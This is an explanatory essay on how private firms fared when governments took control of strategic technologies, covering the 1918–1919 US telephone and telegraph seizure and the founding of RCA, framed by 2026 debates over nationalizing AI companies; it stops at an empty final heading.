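# How private firms fared when states took control of strategic technologies

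## What state control means and how a firm's fortunes can be judged

Between 1917 and the 1980s, governments at war or preparing for it took over, bought, commissioned or broke up private firms whose technology they thought vital: telephone networks, radio, aircraft, plutonium and nuclear reactors. Some firms agreed to what the state wanted before it used or formally threatened compulsion. Others refused terms they could have met, openly or in court. Did the early cooperators end up with more autonomy, profit or influence than the resisters? The answer now matters to companies that build advanced AI. In early 2026 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, clashed with the US Department of War over limits on military use. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* credits that dispute with spreading talk of nationalization beyond specialists. On 1 October,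 Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that President Donald Trump had told the magazine TIME he might take government stakes in the two companies. Trump said no when asked about nationalizing the leading laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. By the end of that month, Ackerman (2026) was demanding nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government have authority to block the training or release of new models, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

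### The forms of state control

State control is the power of a government to decide what a firm makes, for whom and on what terms, even if the government owns no part of it. Nationalization is the narrower act of transferring the firm or its plants to the state, by law or by purchase. Current writing about AI blurs the two. The Cairo Review describes "soft nationalization" as already under way in the United States, meaning that the laboratories stay in private hands while officials gain more say over access and release. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* uses "soft" for government shareholdings. The older terms are better for comparing cases because they distinguish owners who lost a say over their customers from owners who lost a factory.

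The weakest form of state control is a contract with conditions. As a customer, the state sets terms on what the firm must deliver first, how it must guard secrets, or what the state may do with the product. A firm that dislikes the terms can decline and lose the sale. The Anthropic dispute began with this kind of contract.

Patent control reaches further because a patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention. A government that buys up patents, or pressures rival holders to cross-license them (let each other use their patents), can determine who can build a device. The founding of the Radio Corporation of America is the standard example.

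A state that takes a minority stake in a firm becomes a part-owner. Under a deal that Trump announced in August 2025, the US Commerce Department would provide up to $8.9 billion for roughly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals, including warrants, which are rights to acquire shares later, and adds that analysts consider the legal authority for many of the deal structures untested. The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives. The government's "golden share" in US Steel lets it veto some corporate decisions, which a tenth of a company's ordinary shares would not normally allow.

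In a seizure, the state takes possession of a plant or network for a time while ownership stays private, as the United States did with its telephone and telegraph companies in 1918. In a government-owned, contractor-operated plant, the state pays for and keeps the buildings and machines, and a private firm runs them, as DuPont did at a plutonium works. OODA Loop, a trade publication, mentions a proposal to revive the peacetime version of this arrangement for AI, modeled on the Atomic Energy Commission, which took charge of the American bomb plants after 1946. In a full nationalization, the state takes ownership of the whole firm, as France did with Renault and Britain did with Short Brothers. An expropriation is any taking of property by the state against the owner's will, with or without payment.

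These forms of control are ordered by how much the state formally takes, which does not always match how much the firm loses. A company may emerge intact from a seizure that ends after a year, and the loss of one patent can close a business that owns little else. A firm can also operate under several forms at once, running a state-owned plant for one product and selling another on the open market.

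### How the state pays

Nobody knows beforehand what a new technology will cost, so any estimate may be wrong. The firm bears that risk under a fixed-price contract, while the state bears it under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. In the second case, the state repays all the contractor's costs and adds a fee agreed in advance, such as $600,000 on a job expected to cost $10 million.

| Actual cost | State pays, cost plus fixed fee | Firm's profit, cost plus fixed fee | Firm's profit, fixed price of $10.6 million |
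|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $8.6 million | $0.6 million | $2.6 million |
| $10 million | $10.6 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| $12 million | $12.6 million | $0.6 million | loss of $1.4 million |

The firm's fee stays the same whether it overspends or saves money, whereas a fee set as a percentage of actual cost would rise with spending. A fee that is small relative to the cost of the job may still be a high return on the firm's own money. For example, if the state supplies the plant and the contractor ties up only $2 million, a $600,000 fee is a 30 per cent return. At the other extreme, DuPont took a fee of one dollar for the plutonium works.

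Compensation, the sum the state pays an owner for property it takes or uses, raises a different problem, because the parties must agree on what the property is worth. Suppose an invented engine maker, Norfield, has one million shares trading at $50, which gives it a market value of $50 million. Its plant and machines, at cost less wear, are worth $35 million, and it has $10 million in inventory and cash and $15 million in debts, so its asset value is $30 million. The $20 million difference is what investors expect from Norfield's order book, its patents and the engineers who know how to use them, and a balance sheet captures little of that. Compensation based on asset value is therefore harsh on the owners of a firm whose worth lies in knowledge.

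A negotiated price depends on what each side would do if talks failed. Suppose Norfield's owners expect a court to award them the asset value and the case to cost them $3 million. They would then net $27 million by refusing a deal. If the state could build an equivalent works for $55 million, any price between $27 million and $55 million would leave both sides better off than no deal. The midpoint is $41 million. A ministry that cannot wait two years for a new factory will pay more than $55 million, and owners who fear that a court would award nothing will accept less than $27 million.

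A state that is also a firm's main customer can influence its market price, so valuing the firm at that price is not necessarily neutral. If officials hint that they will cancel Norfield's orders, the shares might drop to $28 before the valuation, which would put the market price below the asset value. Owners in that position have as much reason to dispute the valuation date as the method.

### Autonomy, profit and influence

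Autonomy is the power of owners and managers to choose the firm's products, customers and leadership. Profit covers what the firm and its owners earn from fees, sales, compensation, and any later business the work leads to. Influence is how much the firm affects the state's decisions about the technology.

A firm can gain by one measure and lose by another. CBS News reports that Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign days before announcing the Intel deal. That bears on Intel's autonomy, which includes choosing its own leaders. Intel's shares later rose. According to Mint, the government's stake was worth $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion after a selloff. Private shareholders who kept their shares saw the same rise and fall, but the government's purchase did not necessarily cause either. Neither the state nor the firm has to gain at the other's expense.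 *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, by Singh and Reuel, proposes a framework in which dealings between states and AI companies can strengthen or weaken either party politically, economically or technically.

Owners, managers and the firm itself also need separate accounts, because they can fare differently. An owner can lose the company but be compensated for it, and a manager can keep the same job under a new owner. The firm, as a working organization of people and plants, can double in size on state orders while its founder has no part in it. Hugo Junkers and Marcel Bloch both gave their names to aircraft companies, but neither company's record shows how its founder fared. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, argues that government ownership of transformative technology companies reliably brings stagnation, cronyism and competitive decline. Even if that is right about the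 companies, their former owners may have sold at a good price.

Single numbers mislead here more than one might expect. Researchers on multinational companies have often measured who won a negotiation by the share of a local subsidiary that the foreign parent kept. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, points out that a share of 60 per cent means one thing if the parent wanted 100 and the government wanted 50, and quite another if the parent wanted 66 and the government 40. He describes a correction by Donald Lecraw:

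bargaining success = (actual share − government's goal) / (firm's goal − actual share)

The ratio is 10/40, or 0.25, in the first case and 20/6, or about 3.3, in the second. The same 60 per cent is a poor result for one firm and a good one for the other, so any judgement has to start from what each side wanted.

A judgment of a firm's fortunes also needs to specify a date. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) cites a study of foreign subsidiaries in India between 1973 and 1985 that separated success in any one negotiation from the trend over several, because different factors may drive each. Similarly, a firm's position about five years after its choice can differ from its position after about twenty.

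### The obsolescing bargain

One well-known theory predicts the direction of that trend. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a multinational company's bargain with its host country decays, an idea that Eden (2000) places in the natural resource sector. For example, before a mining company digs, it can still go to another country, and it has skills that the government lacks, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has spent its money on shafts and machinery that it cannot carry away, the government has leverage over it. If the mine earns far more than anyone expected and the profits flow abroad, the government starts to think it is paying too much. Local engineers have meanwhile learned the trade. The government then reopens the terms, and the result can range from higher taxes to expropriation.

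The wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s fits this account, though even then firms in the same industry fared differently. When Chile nationalized the copper mines of two American companies, Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investments, while Anaconda, which had no allies in the country, got nothing. Eden and colleagues take this from a study Theodore Moran published in 1973, two years after Chile nationalized Kennecott, so it is evidence only about the short run.

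The pattern is weaker outside mining and oil. Kobrin studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries and found that their bargaining power did not inherently decline as it did in natural resources. Power could shift to the government where the technology was mature and the subsidiary had few ties to a worldwide production network. Where technology kept changing, the company's position weakened very slowly and sometimes improved. Vernon himself had argued that firms won back their early advantage when an industry's technology grew more demanding or the efficient scale of production rose. In the Mexican car industry, according to research that Eden and colleagues summarize, the government was strongest when foreign makers first wanted access to the market, and the makers grew stronger once local suppliers and dealers depended on them. By 2004 most scholars of international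 business thought the model was no longer useful. Eden and colleagues disagreed. They kept its core idea that outcomes depend on each side's goals, resources and constraints, but dropped the assumption that the firm's position must get worse.

The companies Vernon described were foreign and could go elsewhere, at least before they invested. An aircraft maker facing its own government in wartime usually cannot, and that government writes the law and may be the only buyer, so the firm's bargaining power should decline faster. But military technology changes quickly, and if Kobrin's finding carries over, a firm whose next design the state still needs should keep much of that power. Under this theory, a firm deciding whether to cooperate early has a reason to sign soon, because terms are best before the factory is built and the know-how has spread. But signing often means building the factory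 and teaching the state's engineers, which weakens the firm's bargaining position.

### Why cooperators and resisters are hard to compare

Comparing how firms that cooperated with the state and firms that resisted it fared can give the wrong answer, because firms choose their course partly by how strong they are. A company with rare skills and money in the bank can refuse the state's terms, while one near bankruptcy accepts them.

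In a hypothetical group of twenty firms, ten are strong and would score 100 some years later if they resisted, and ten are weak and would score 40. Cooperation adds 10 points to any firm's score. Eight of the strong firms resist and two cooperate, while eight of the weak firms cooperate and two resist. The resisters average 88 and the cooperators 62, so cooperation appears to lower a firm's score by 26 points, although it helped every firm that chose it. The error can also run the other way. If states offer their best terms to the strongest firms, those firms will sign early, and the effects of their strength will be mistaken for benefits of cooperation.

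States also treat firms unequally. A ministry may send one company a polite request and another an ultimatum, because it distrusts the second firm's owner or needs its product more. The second firm then has almost no chance to count as an early cooperator, because the threat came with the demand. Requests also differ in substance. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, mentions Anthropic's confrontation with the government alongside OpenAI's acceptance of a supervised release for its GPT-5.6 model. The confrontation concerned military use and the supervised release concerned a product launch, so comparing them is a poor test of whether resistance benefits a firm.

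Surviving firms are easier to study than failed ones because they keep archives and may commission company histories, whereas a failed firm's papers end up with a liquidator, if anywhere. Surveys of existing companies also favour survivors. Kobrin removed eleven of the firms he contacted from his population because they no longer manufactured in developing countries. They may have left for ordinary commercial reasons, but any that left because of government pressure were cases of the decay he was looking for.

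A handful of historical cases cannot solve all these problems. It helps to establish what alternatives the firm and the state each had when the state made its demand, since that shows whether a firm that signed was in a strong position or had little choice. It helps more to compare firms that faced the same government in the same years but responded differently, as some of the German aircraft makers did.

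## The American telephone and telegraph companies under government control, 1918 to 1919

In the summer of 1918 the United States government took over the country's telephones and telegraphs under a single law, and the presidents of the three largest companies responded differently. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) headed the Bell System, a group of local telephone companies connected by AT&T's long-distance lines. Western Union dominated the telegraph business. Its much smaller rival, Postal Telegraph, belonged to the same group as the Commercial Cable Company, and Clarence Mackay ran both. In *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* (1918), Postmaster General Albert Burleson put the physical value of Bell's property at about $1.2 billion, Western Union's at no more than $155 million and Postal's at no more than $28 million.

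### A wartime law

Since 1913, Burleson had wanted the Post Office to take over the country's telephone and telegraph lines. In December of that year he disclosed that his department was studying a purchase, and the next month he sent the Senate a report of nearly 150 pages in favor of public ownership. Mackay condemned the plan, and AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, also opposed it publicly, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Mackay Opposes Sec. Burleson*. Also in December 1913, AT&T promised to stop buying competing telephone companies in order to settle an antitrust case. The promise became known as the Kingsbury Commitment, after Nathan Kingsbury, the vice president who negotiated it.

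*The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how the war gave Burleson his chance to bring the wires under government control. Telegraph operators were threatening to strike against Western Union, which refused to accept a union. In July 1918 three cabinet members asked Congress to let the president take over the wires if necessary. The Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Control of Telephone Communications* (1937) reprints their testimony. Newton Baker, the Secretary of War, did not think this was a military necessity "at this minute". Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, whose department had controlled the radio stations since April 1917, said government control "ought to last forever". Burleson predicted that if the Post Office ran the wires as well as it ran the mail, they would probably never return to private hands.

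Congress limited control to the war because it had already heard proposals to make it permanent. A bill for permanent operation had died in committee earlier in the year, and one congressman told the House that everybody knew Postmaster General Albert Burleson was a "bug" on government ownership. Under the resolution that President Woodrow Wilson signed on 16 July 1918, control had to end when he proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of the peace treaty. The president would also set just compensation. An owner who thought the sum too low would receive 75 per cent of it and could sue for more.

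Wilson had given assurances that he would use the power only if the telegraph workers struck. The union had already called off its July strike, but six days after signing the power into law he proclaimed the seizure of every telephone and telegraph system, effective at midnight on 31 July.

### Vail's offer and the October contract

Burleson called Vail to Washington on 29 July, and many people expected him to dismiss Vail immediately. Vail told the two vice presidents traveling with him that he had never felt so helpless, because the officials had taken the company's property and probably meant to keep it. At the meeting he pledged the help of AT&T's whole staff. On compensation he said, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." Burleson, who had expected an autocrat who cared about profits and his own salary, came to treat Vail as a confidential adviser and assured him that he did not plan to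 run the telephones permanently. This account comes from Vail's biographer, who heard part of it from Burleson, and it flatters both men. By 29 November, however, Burleson had drafted a statement for Wilson urging Congress to extend government control and provide for buying the companies.

Vail's offer also carried limited risk. He could not stop the takeover, and if Burleson named a poor figure, AT&T could still take its 75 per cent and go to court. Burleson was in a weak position too, because the Post Office had no experience of running a telephone network and Congress had given him almost no guidance on how to do it. After long conferences, AT&T submitted a proposal for its own compensation on 4 October, and Burleson accepted it the next day.

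The government agreed to pay the system's taxes and charges and to keep the plant in its existing state of repair. AT&T could inspect the books, and its shareholders would continue to receive their dividend of eight dollars a share. AT&T also kept its income from its subsidiaries, the local Bell companies, which continued to pay it a licence fee of 4.5 per cent.

The contract set depreciation, the yearly allowance for wear on poles, cables and switchboards, at 5.72 per cent of the value of the plant, enough to replace it in about seventeen and a half years. The government had to cover this allowance as a cost, so AT&T would gain if the equipment lasted longer. Janson and Yoo call the rate fairly generous.

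The government indemnified AT&T against any losses or claims arising from government operation of the system, so the company could no longer lose money on its telephones. The arrangement resembled a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, with AT&T's old rate of return in place of the fee.

### AT&T's year as the government's manager

Burleson's first order told everyone at the companies to continue in the same job under the same superiors. In December he handed operations to a board of four executives: two from AT&T, one from Western Union and one representing the independent telephone companies. Mackay's group had no seat. By March 1919 AT&T's general counsel, comptroller and acting chief engineer were doing the same work for the government-controlled Bell lines as for AT&T, which still paid them. Kingsbury later testified that Burleson had not interfered in AT&T's operations.

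Burleson and Vail both considered competing telephone systems wasteful. In August 1918 Burleson ordered companies to continue with mergers they had already planned, and to plan others where the public clearly wanted them. He appointed Kingsbury, who had signed the promise to stop buying competitors, and the president of an independent company to negotiate the mergers. Burleson eventually approved 34 consolidations.

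Janson and Yoo see these orders as an overlooked cause of the Bell monopoly. Bell's share of the market had fallen to about half by 1907 but reached 80 per cent by 1934. Historians have usually attributed the recovery either to natural monopoly or to weak antitrust enforcement. A natural monopoly is a business that one large firm can run more cheaply than several small ones, but Janson and Yoo cite government figures for 1916 in which operating costs per telephone rose with the number of telephones a company served. An operator at a manual switchboard could reach only about 10,000 lines, so a growing city needed more exchanges and expensive trunk lines between them. As for weak antitrust enforcement, Bell's purchases of competitors' lines dropped after the 1913 promise and stayed low for three years, but spiked in 1918 under Burleson.

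The timing suggests that Burleson's orders contributed to Bell's purchases, but it is not enough to separate their effect from other causes. Bell's purchases had already increased in 1917, when independents facing costly competition sought mergers. Purchases fell again in 1919 and 1920, and in 1921 Congress removed telephone mergers from antitrust review altogether. The 34 consolidations were also few compared with the country's more than 8,000 independent companies. Burleson helped AT&T expand, but the 1921 law probably helped more.

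Burleson's effect on prices is clearer. Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) explains that AT&T had long wanted to charge new customers for installation but needed state regulators' approval. Four weeks into federal control, Burleson introduced an installation charge of $5 to $15, supposedly to save scarce labor and materials. After the armistice he cut it to $3.50 and kept it. He raised long-distance rates by 20 per cent in January 1919, which brought AT&T about $10 million, and approved higher local rates in March. The increases totaled roughly $50 million. Authorities in ten states won injunctions against some of them. AT&T then lent the Post Office a senior lawyer to help defend the increases, and on 2 June the U.S. Supreme Court upheld federal control of the telephones, including local rates, in *Dakota Central Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919).

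The system still lost money, and under the contract the government owed AT&T $13 million. The company waived $4 million for a quick settlement. Federal Communications Commission staff, writing during an investigation of AT&T, blamed the deficit on the terms of the contract and the way Burleson had organized control, since the same people had run the system before, during and after government control. Kingsbury said the deficit arose because rates had risen later than costs. He had a point, because AT&T's payroll alone had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, more than the rate increases brought in. The rate increases that look like a reward for cooperation were therefore partly compensation for inflation, and state regulators might have granted some of them anyway.

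Vail had begun campaigning for the return of the wires in May, and he campaigned harder after the Supreme Court ruled. AT&T wanted to keep the new rates for a year, but Congress allowed up to four months. The companies got their property back at midnight on 31 July 1919. Burleson sent Vail a letter of thanks, signed "your sincere friend".

### Mackay's refusal

On 18 November 1918, a week after the armistice, Burleson ordered the telegraph companies to operate as one system. He also took over the undersea cables, under a proclamation Wilson had dated 2 November. Unification threatened Mackay far more than Vail, because AT&T was the company that other telephone companies merged into, while Postal competed with a company more than five times its size and would no longer be distinct from it under combined operation. Mackay also believed that Burleson was using wartime control to bring about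 permanent government ownership, according to the biographical entry *Clarence Hungerford Mackay*.

According to Janson and Yoo, Burleson first planned to put Western Union's European cables under Commercial Cable, but Mackay refused to join the two systems. In December Burleson removed Commercial Cable's managers from the cable service and put Western Union's president, Newcomb Carlton, in charge of both companies' lines. Mackay's side kept resisting. In March 1919 Burleson also dismissed Mackay as president of Postal Telegraph, along with other officers and the directors, and installed the operating board's representative of the independent telephone companies. According to Purple Motes, Burleson called Mackay's company a "parasite".

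Mackay also went to court. Commercial Cable and the Commercial Pacific Cable Company argued that Wilson had no power to take the cables and no good reason to, and that the provision for compensation was inadequate. The trial court dismissed their suits. They appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, and while it was considering the case, the government returned the cables with all the revenue earned in the meantime, which it had kept in a separate account. The owners conceded that this was financially satisfactory but still wanted a ruling. In *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson* (1919), the Court declared the dispute moot and set aside the decisions against the companies. It is uncertain whether the lawsuits hastened the return, because the fighting in the war had ended and the government had less reason to hold the cables.

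The quarrel over Postal's telegraph lines lasted longer. According to the newspaper report *Declare Postal Telegraph Profits Sought to Make Good U. S. Losses*, the company's secretary, William Deegan, said in May 1920 that Postal had earned $4,029,195 under federal control and that Burleson had awarded it $1,680,000. Burleson's office may have calculated the award as 6 per cent of $28 million, the upper limit he had given for Postal's physical value, since the figures match exactly. If so, Postal was to receive a return on its assets, whereas AT&T's contract maintained its existing payouts.

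Burleson claimed the surplus for the government. Postal replied that it would welcome a suit to recover the money, so it evidently still had the money. Deegan also complained that Western Union and Bell had received $10,210,681 more than they earned, and that Burleson wanted Postal's profits to cover Western Union's losses. Deegan was arguing his employer's case, but his total is at least consistent with the $9 million that AT&T accepted.

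Because of Burleson, Mackay lost his job for some months and his company went through a long dispute over money, but the business survived intact. Mackay returned to the presidency of Postal after the government gave back the wires. In 1921 his companies operated some 330,000 miles of wire and 20,000 miles of cable, including five cables between America and Europe. Later in the decade, Time reported, they bought the Federal Telegraph Company's land and marine radio system on the Pacific coast.

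### Western Union and the limits of the comparison

Carlton told a Senate committee on 9 July 1918 that he saw no need for the government to take over the telegraphs, and even less need to take over the telephones. But he had also said publicly that he would prefer government control to giving in to the union, and Burleson disliked unions too. When Vail worried that AT&T would be unable to raise capital under government control, Carlton told him, "It's your salvation," explaining that the government could raise the company's rates. Once control began, Carlton worked with Burleson, who put him in charge of Mackay's cables and gave Western Union a seat on the operating board. Carlton's opposition to the law did Western Union no visible harm, whereas Mackay got into trouble for disobeying orders once it was in force.

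AT&T is an awkward example of early cooperation because Vail made his offer under compulsion, a week after Wilson had proclaimed possession of the company's lines. Accounts disagree about what AT&T wanted before the proclamation. According to a company legend, Vail told Wilson in early 1918 that he might as well take the telephones, having already taken the railroads. The Federal Communications Commission concluded that the Bell System did not oppose federal control, but the commission's staff found no record of a definite position either way. In 1919 Kingsbury denied that AT&T had supported the takeover and said both congressional committees had refused to hear him. Government control was unpopular by then, so he had reason to distance the company from it.

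The difference in size is a bigger problem for the comparison. By Burleson's own estimates, Bell's property was worth more than forty times Postal's. He could put an outsider in charge of Postal, but he had nobody to replace the Bell System's managers, so he might have had to offer AT&T good terms even if Vail had been hostile. Burleson's treatment of Western Union suggests that he could overlook earlier opposition, though he needed that company too.

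The two men also faced different demands. Burleson asked Vail to help build the unified telephone system that Vail had advocated for years, and he asked Mackay to combine with his main competitor. If Burleson had told Vail to put AT&T's lines under a rival's management, Vail might have gone to court as well.

Higher rates and a large strike of telephone operators in New England in April 1919 turned the public, the unions and the state regulators against government control. Proposals to revive it failed in the 1920s. Their failure was the most lasting benefit of the episode for the companies, and it protected Mackay's Postal as much as AT&T.

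## The Radio Corporation of America and the end of American Marconi

While the Post Office ran the country's telephones, the US Navy ran the radio stations it had taken over when the United States entered the war. Most of the private coastal stations belonged to American Marconi (the Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America), a subsidiary of the British Marconi company. In November 1919 the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), a new firm controlled by the electrical manufacturer General Electric (GE), took over American Marconi's business and staff. No law ordered the change and the government bought no shares. Naval officers had pressed for it, but historians disagree about how much influence they had.

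### The alternator and the British cables

Early radio stations transmitted with electric sparks. Each spark produced a burst of radio waves that quickly died away and spread over many frequencies, so stations interfered with one another. A continuous wave keeps its strength and occupies a single frequency. Ernst Alexanderson, an engineer at GE, generated continuous waves with an alternator, a rotating generator like those that supply household current but running at a much higher frequency, about 22,000 cycles a second in his largest model.

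*The Continuous Wave* (Aitken 1985) describes the alternator's success at American Marconi's station in New Brunswick, New Jersey, which the Navy was then operating. A 50-kilowatt alternator gave better transatlantic service than either the 350-kilowatt spark transmitter already there or a 100-kilowatt arc, the other device then available for making continuous waves at high power. GE added a 200-kilowatt alternator in September 1918, and it carried most of the radio traffic with Europe for the next year and a half.

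The Marconi companies needed these machines to modernize their stations, and in March 1919 they offered to buy 24. GE expected to build about two a month, so other customers would have had to wait until the summer or autumn of 1921. Lieutenant Commander Stanford Hooper, who was in charge of the Navy's radio equipment, expected the Marconi companies to dominate long-distance radio by then, even without an exclusive contract.

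His fear came from the war. Cable messages between the United States and Europe had passed through Britain, where censors delayed them, and American merchants complained that British officials gave their trade secrets to British competitors. Britain denied it. Aitken thinks that conclusive proof was hard to obtain and that the Americans exaggerated Britain's dominance. At the Paris peace talks Arthur Balfour, the British foreign secretary, pointed out that Britain controlled only the one transatlantic cable it had captured from Germany. American companies owned or leased the other thirteen.

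### Federal's patents and Daniels's bid for public ownership

The Navy had already blocked one Marconi purchase. Federal Telegraph, a small Californian company, built arc transmitters, mainly for the Navy. In April 1918 a lawyer for British Marconi told a naval officer that Marconi was about to buy Federal's patents for $1.6 million. In May the Navy bought them for the same price, along with Federal's radio stations. The Navy could already use the patents, so it bought them to keep them from Marconi.

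Federal therefore had another buyer and gave up little by choosing the Navy. It could keep making transmitters, though it needed permission to sell them for use in the United States. Its shareholders did less well, because only about $1 million reached the company after a large commission went to a firm that Federal's president, Washington Dodge, controlled with his associates. Some of the other directors had not known of his interest in the firm, and he resigned in January 1919.

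On 30 November 1918, after the armistice, the Navy paid American Marconi $1.45 million for 45 coastal stations and the equipment on 330 ships. The purchase suited Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels, who wanted the government to own all American radio stations. The Navy had at first wanted only the ship equipment, but American Marconi said its coastal stations would be useless without it and asked the Navy to buy both. Congress had not authorized the purchase, and some members later threatened Daniels with impeachment. The only long-distance stations still privately owned were American Marconi's, which were under temporary Navy control.

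Daniels also asked Congress to give the Navy exclusive ownership of commercial radio. Radio companies and amateurs opposed the bill, and the Republicans had just won control of the next Congress. A House committee unanimously shelved the bill on 16 January 1919. Aitken thinks Daniels might have won a narrower bill covering only coastal stations. Daniels tried again in July 1919 with letters to the leaders of both houses, according to Merrill's *Radio Corporation of America (RCA) Origin and the Navy*.

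Without a new law, the Navy would have to return the New Brunswick station, and American Marconi could then re-equip it. Buying patents had worked with Federal, but it would not solve this problem because GE's lead in alternators came mostly from the skill of its engineers and machinists. The Navy therefore had to rely on persuasion.

### The April meetings

GE had spent about $1 million on the alternator and had no large customer in sight except the Marconi companies, but its talks with them were going badly. The two sides had agreed on a price of about $125,000 per machine, but GE also wanted a share of each station's revenue, at first 7.5 per cent and then 5. Edward Nally, who ran American Marconi, refused to pay a royalty and offered an extra $1 million instead, which GE turned down.

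On 29 March Owen Young, GE's vice-president and general counsel, wrote to Franklin Roosevelt, who was acting as Navy secretary while Daniels was in Europe. Young told him about the talks and suggested a meeting. Roosevelt asked GE not to sign anything before a conference on 11 April. Hooper did not want to wait that long, so he telephoned a friend who sold radio equipment for GE and arranged a meeting in New York on 8 April.

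Rear Admiral William Bullard, the Navy's new director of communications, spoke first, asking GE's executives, as patriotic Americans, not to sell alternators to either Marconi company. Young answered that GE had to recover its investment, so after lunch Hooper proposed that an American-controlled company buy the alternators and run a long-distance radio service. The Navy would do all it properly could to get that company a monopoly. GE formally broke off the Marconi talks the next day.

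This is Aitken's account. The Navy's own history, Howeth's *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (1963), places the proposal some days later, at a meeting in Washington that Young requested because GE had lost its only buyer. In Howeth's version, GE's directors gave up a large order after appeals to their patriotism, without knowing what would replace it. Aitken's version relies heavily on the recollections of Hooper, who was keen to have his role recorded. But GE's patent lawyer, A. G. Davis, also described the Navy's offer of a monopoly in a report he wrote five weeks after the meeting, which makes Aitken's order of events more likely.

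### The charter that Daniels would not sign

Davis and a naval officer then drafted an agreement for Congress to ratify as the new company's federal charter. The government would keep its own long-distance messages and communication with ships. The company would build an international chain of stations for commercial traffic, and the government would permanently assign it frequencies. Each side would license its patents to the other, and a senior naval officer would attend board meetings.

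What the draft promised about a monopoly is less clear. According to Howeth, the Navy agreed to urge Congress to grant one over low-frequency radio, the band then used for long distances. Aitken examined what appears to be the final draft, dated 3 May, and found that the drafters had removed all references to monopoly privileges. The written terms may therefore have offered GE less than Bullard and Hooper had offered in person.

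Daniels returned from Europe at the end of May. He told GE that he had the authority to sign and saw great value in the agreement, but that it seemed to create a monopoly, so he wanted to consult the Cabinet and Congress first. He repeated that he favored government ownership. He promised that the Navy would not let Federal build arc transmitters for commercial use until he had made a final decision. Young asked Hooper whether a transoceanic radio company would be profitable, and Hooper said yes. GE's directors decided to go ahead without a charter.

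GE did not want to compete with American Marconi, which already had stations, trained operators and agreements to exchange messages with foreign companies. Nally also had good reasons to negotiate. Because his company had British owners, the State Department had refused in 1915 to help it win concessions in South America. The Navy was also obstructing its attempts to modernize. In late April Hooper told him that the Navy had no complaint against the American managers but was determined to remove foreign control. By then Nally had written in his diary that the only solution was for the new American company to buy out the British. When Young suggested on 12 May that American Marconi join GE in forming the company, Nally was receptive.

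Nally and Davis then went to London and negotiated for two months. The British directors were reluctant to sell, but they believed that Congress might outlaw foreign control of radio stations on American soil, which might leave them with less than they would get by selling now. On 5 September 1919 they sold GE 364,826 shares. Merrill gives the price as $3.5 million, which is about $9.60 a share.

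GE incorporated RCA in Delaware on 17 October. The articles of incorporation required directors and officers to be American citizens, and foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 per cent of the stock. The articles also allowed the government to take part in the company's affairs, but only as far as the directors thought advisable. The board invited President Woodrow Wilson to name a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings. Wilson approved Bullard, who attended 29 of the 32 meetings that Howeth counts.

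### How far the Navy created RCA

The College of New Jersey's *The Radio Corporation of America* states that the Navy "encouraged" GE to buy American Marconi. White's *Big Business and Radio (1915-1922)* describes extensive government pressure on American Marconi to sell. Howeth, a retired naval captain, traces the initiative to Wilson. In his account, British prime minister David Lloyd George made a remark about radio at a breakfast in Paris that prompted Wilson to send Young a message, through Bullard, about protecting American interests.

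The evidence for that message is weak. Wilson's part in the affair did not come under scrutiny until 1929, when he and Bullard were both dead. Howeth fills several gaps with statements about what Wilson and Bullard must have known or discussed. According to Hooper, Bullard arrived in Washington knowing only that Wilson thought something about radio was important, and had "no inkling" what it was until Hooper told him about the alternators. Yet within days Bullard was telling Young, as a state secret, that the president personally wanted GE to refuse the sale. Aitken is surprised that Young, an experienced negotiator, did not question this, and suspects he saw that asking was not in GE's interest.

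GE's files also show that several of its staff were losing interest in the Marconi deal before Bullard and Hooper asked the company, on the Navy's behalf, to abandon it. In October 1917 one of its engineers warned from London against letting Marconi control the alternator. Back at GE in January 1918, he explained that Marconi bought up competitors and then stopped developing their systems. On 31 March 1919 the manager who handled radio sales suggested approaching Western Union or Postal Telegraph instead. Four days later Alexanderson wrote that he would rather see Marconi adopt some other system than give up the royalty.

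Aitken nevertheless thinks GE would have reached some agreement with Marconi if no alternative had appeared, and the Navy provided one. Young told Hooper in 1922 that Hooper had been the "initial and inspiring influence" behind RCA. RCA was unpopular by then and had much to gain from the Navy's goodwill, but Aitken doubts Young would have been so explicit if the claim were untrue.

The Navy probably contributed most by weakening the British position. Its opposition left American Marconi with poor prospects under British ownership and made the threat of legislation believable. GE supplied the money, conducted the negotiations and wrote the terms. The government had no shares in RCA, no signed agreement with it and no vote on its board, so saying that the Navy created RCA gives the Navy too much credit.

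The Navy also failed to keep the alternator out of foreign hands. In 1921 GE finished helping British Marconi install one at its station in Carnarvon, Wales. Poland and Sweden had alternators by 1924, and Japan built its own from GE's blueprints. Vacuum tubes soon made the machines obsolete. RCA planned ten for its showcase station on Long Island, but White estimates it built only about a fifth of the planned alternator facilities.

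### Shares, patents and jobs

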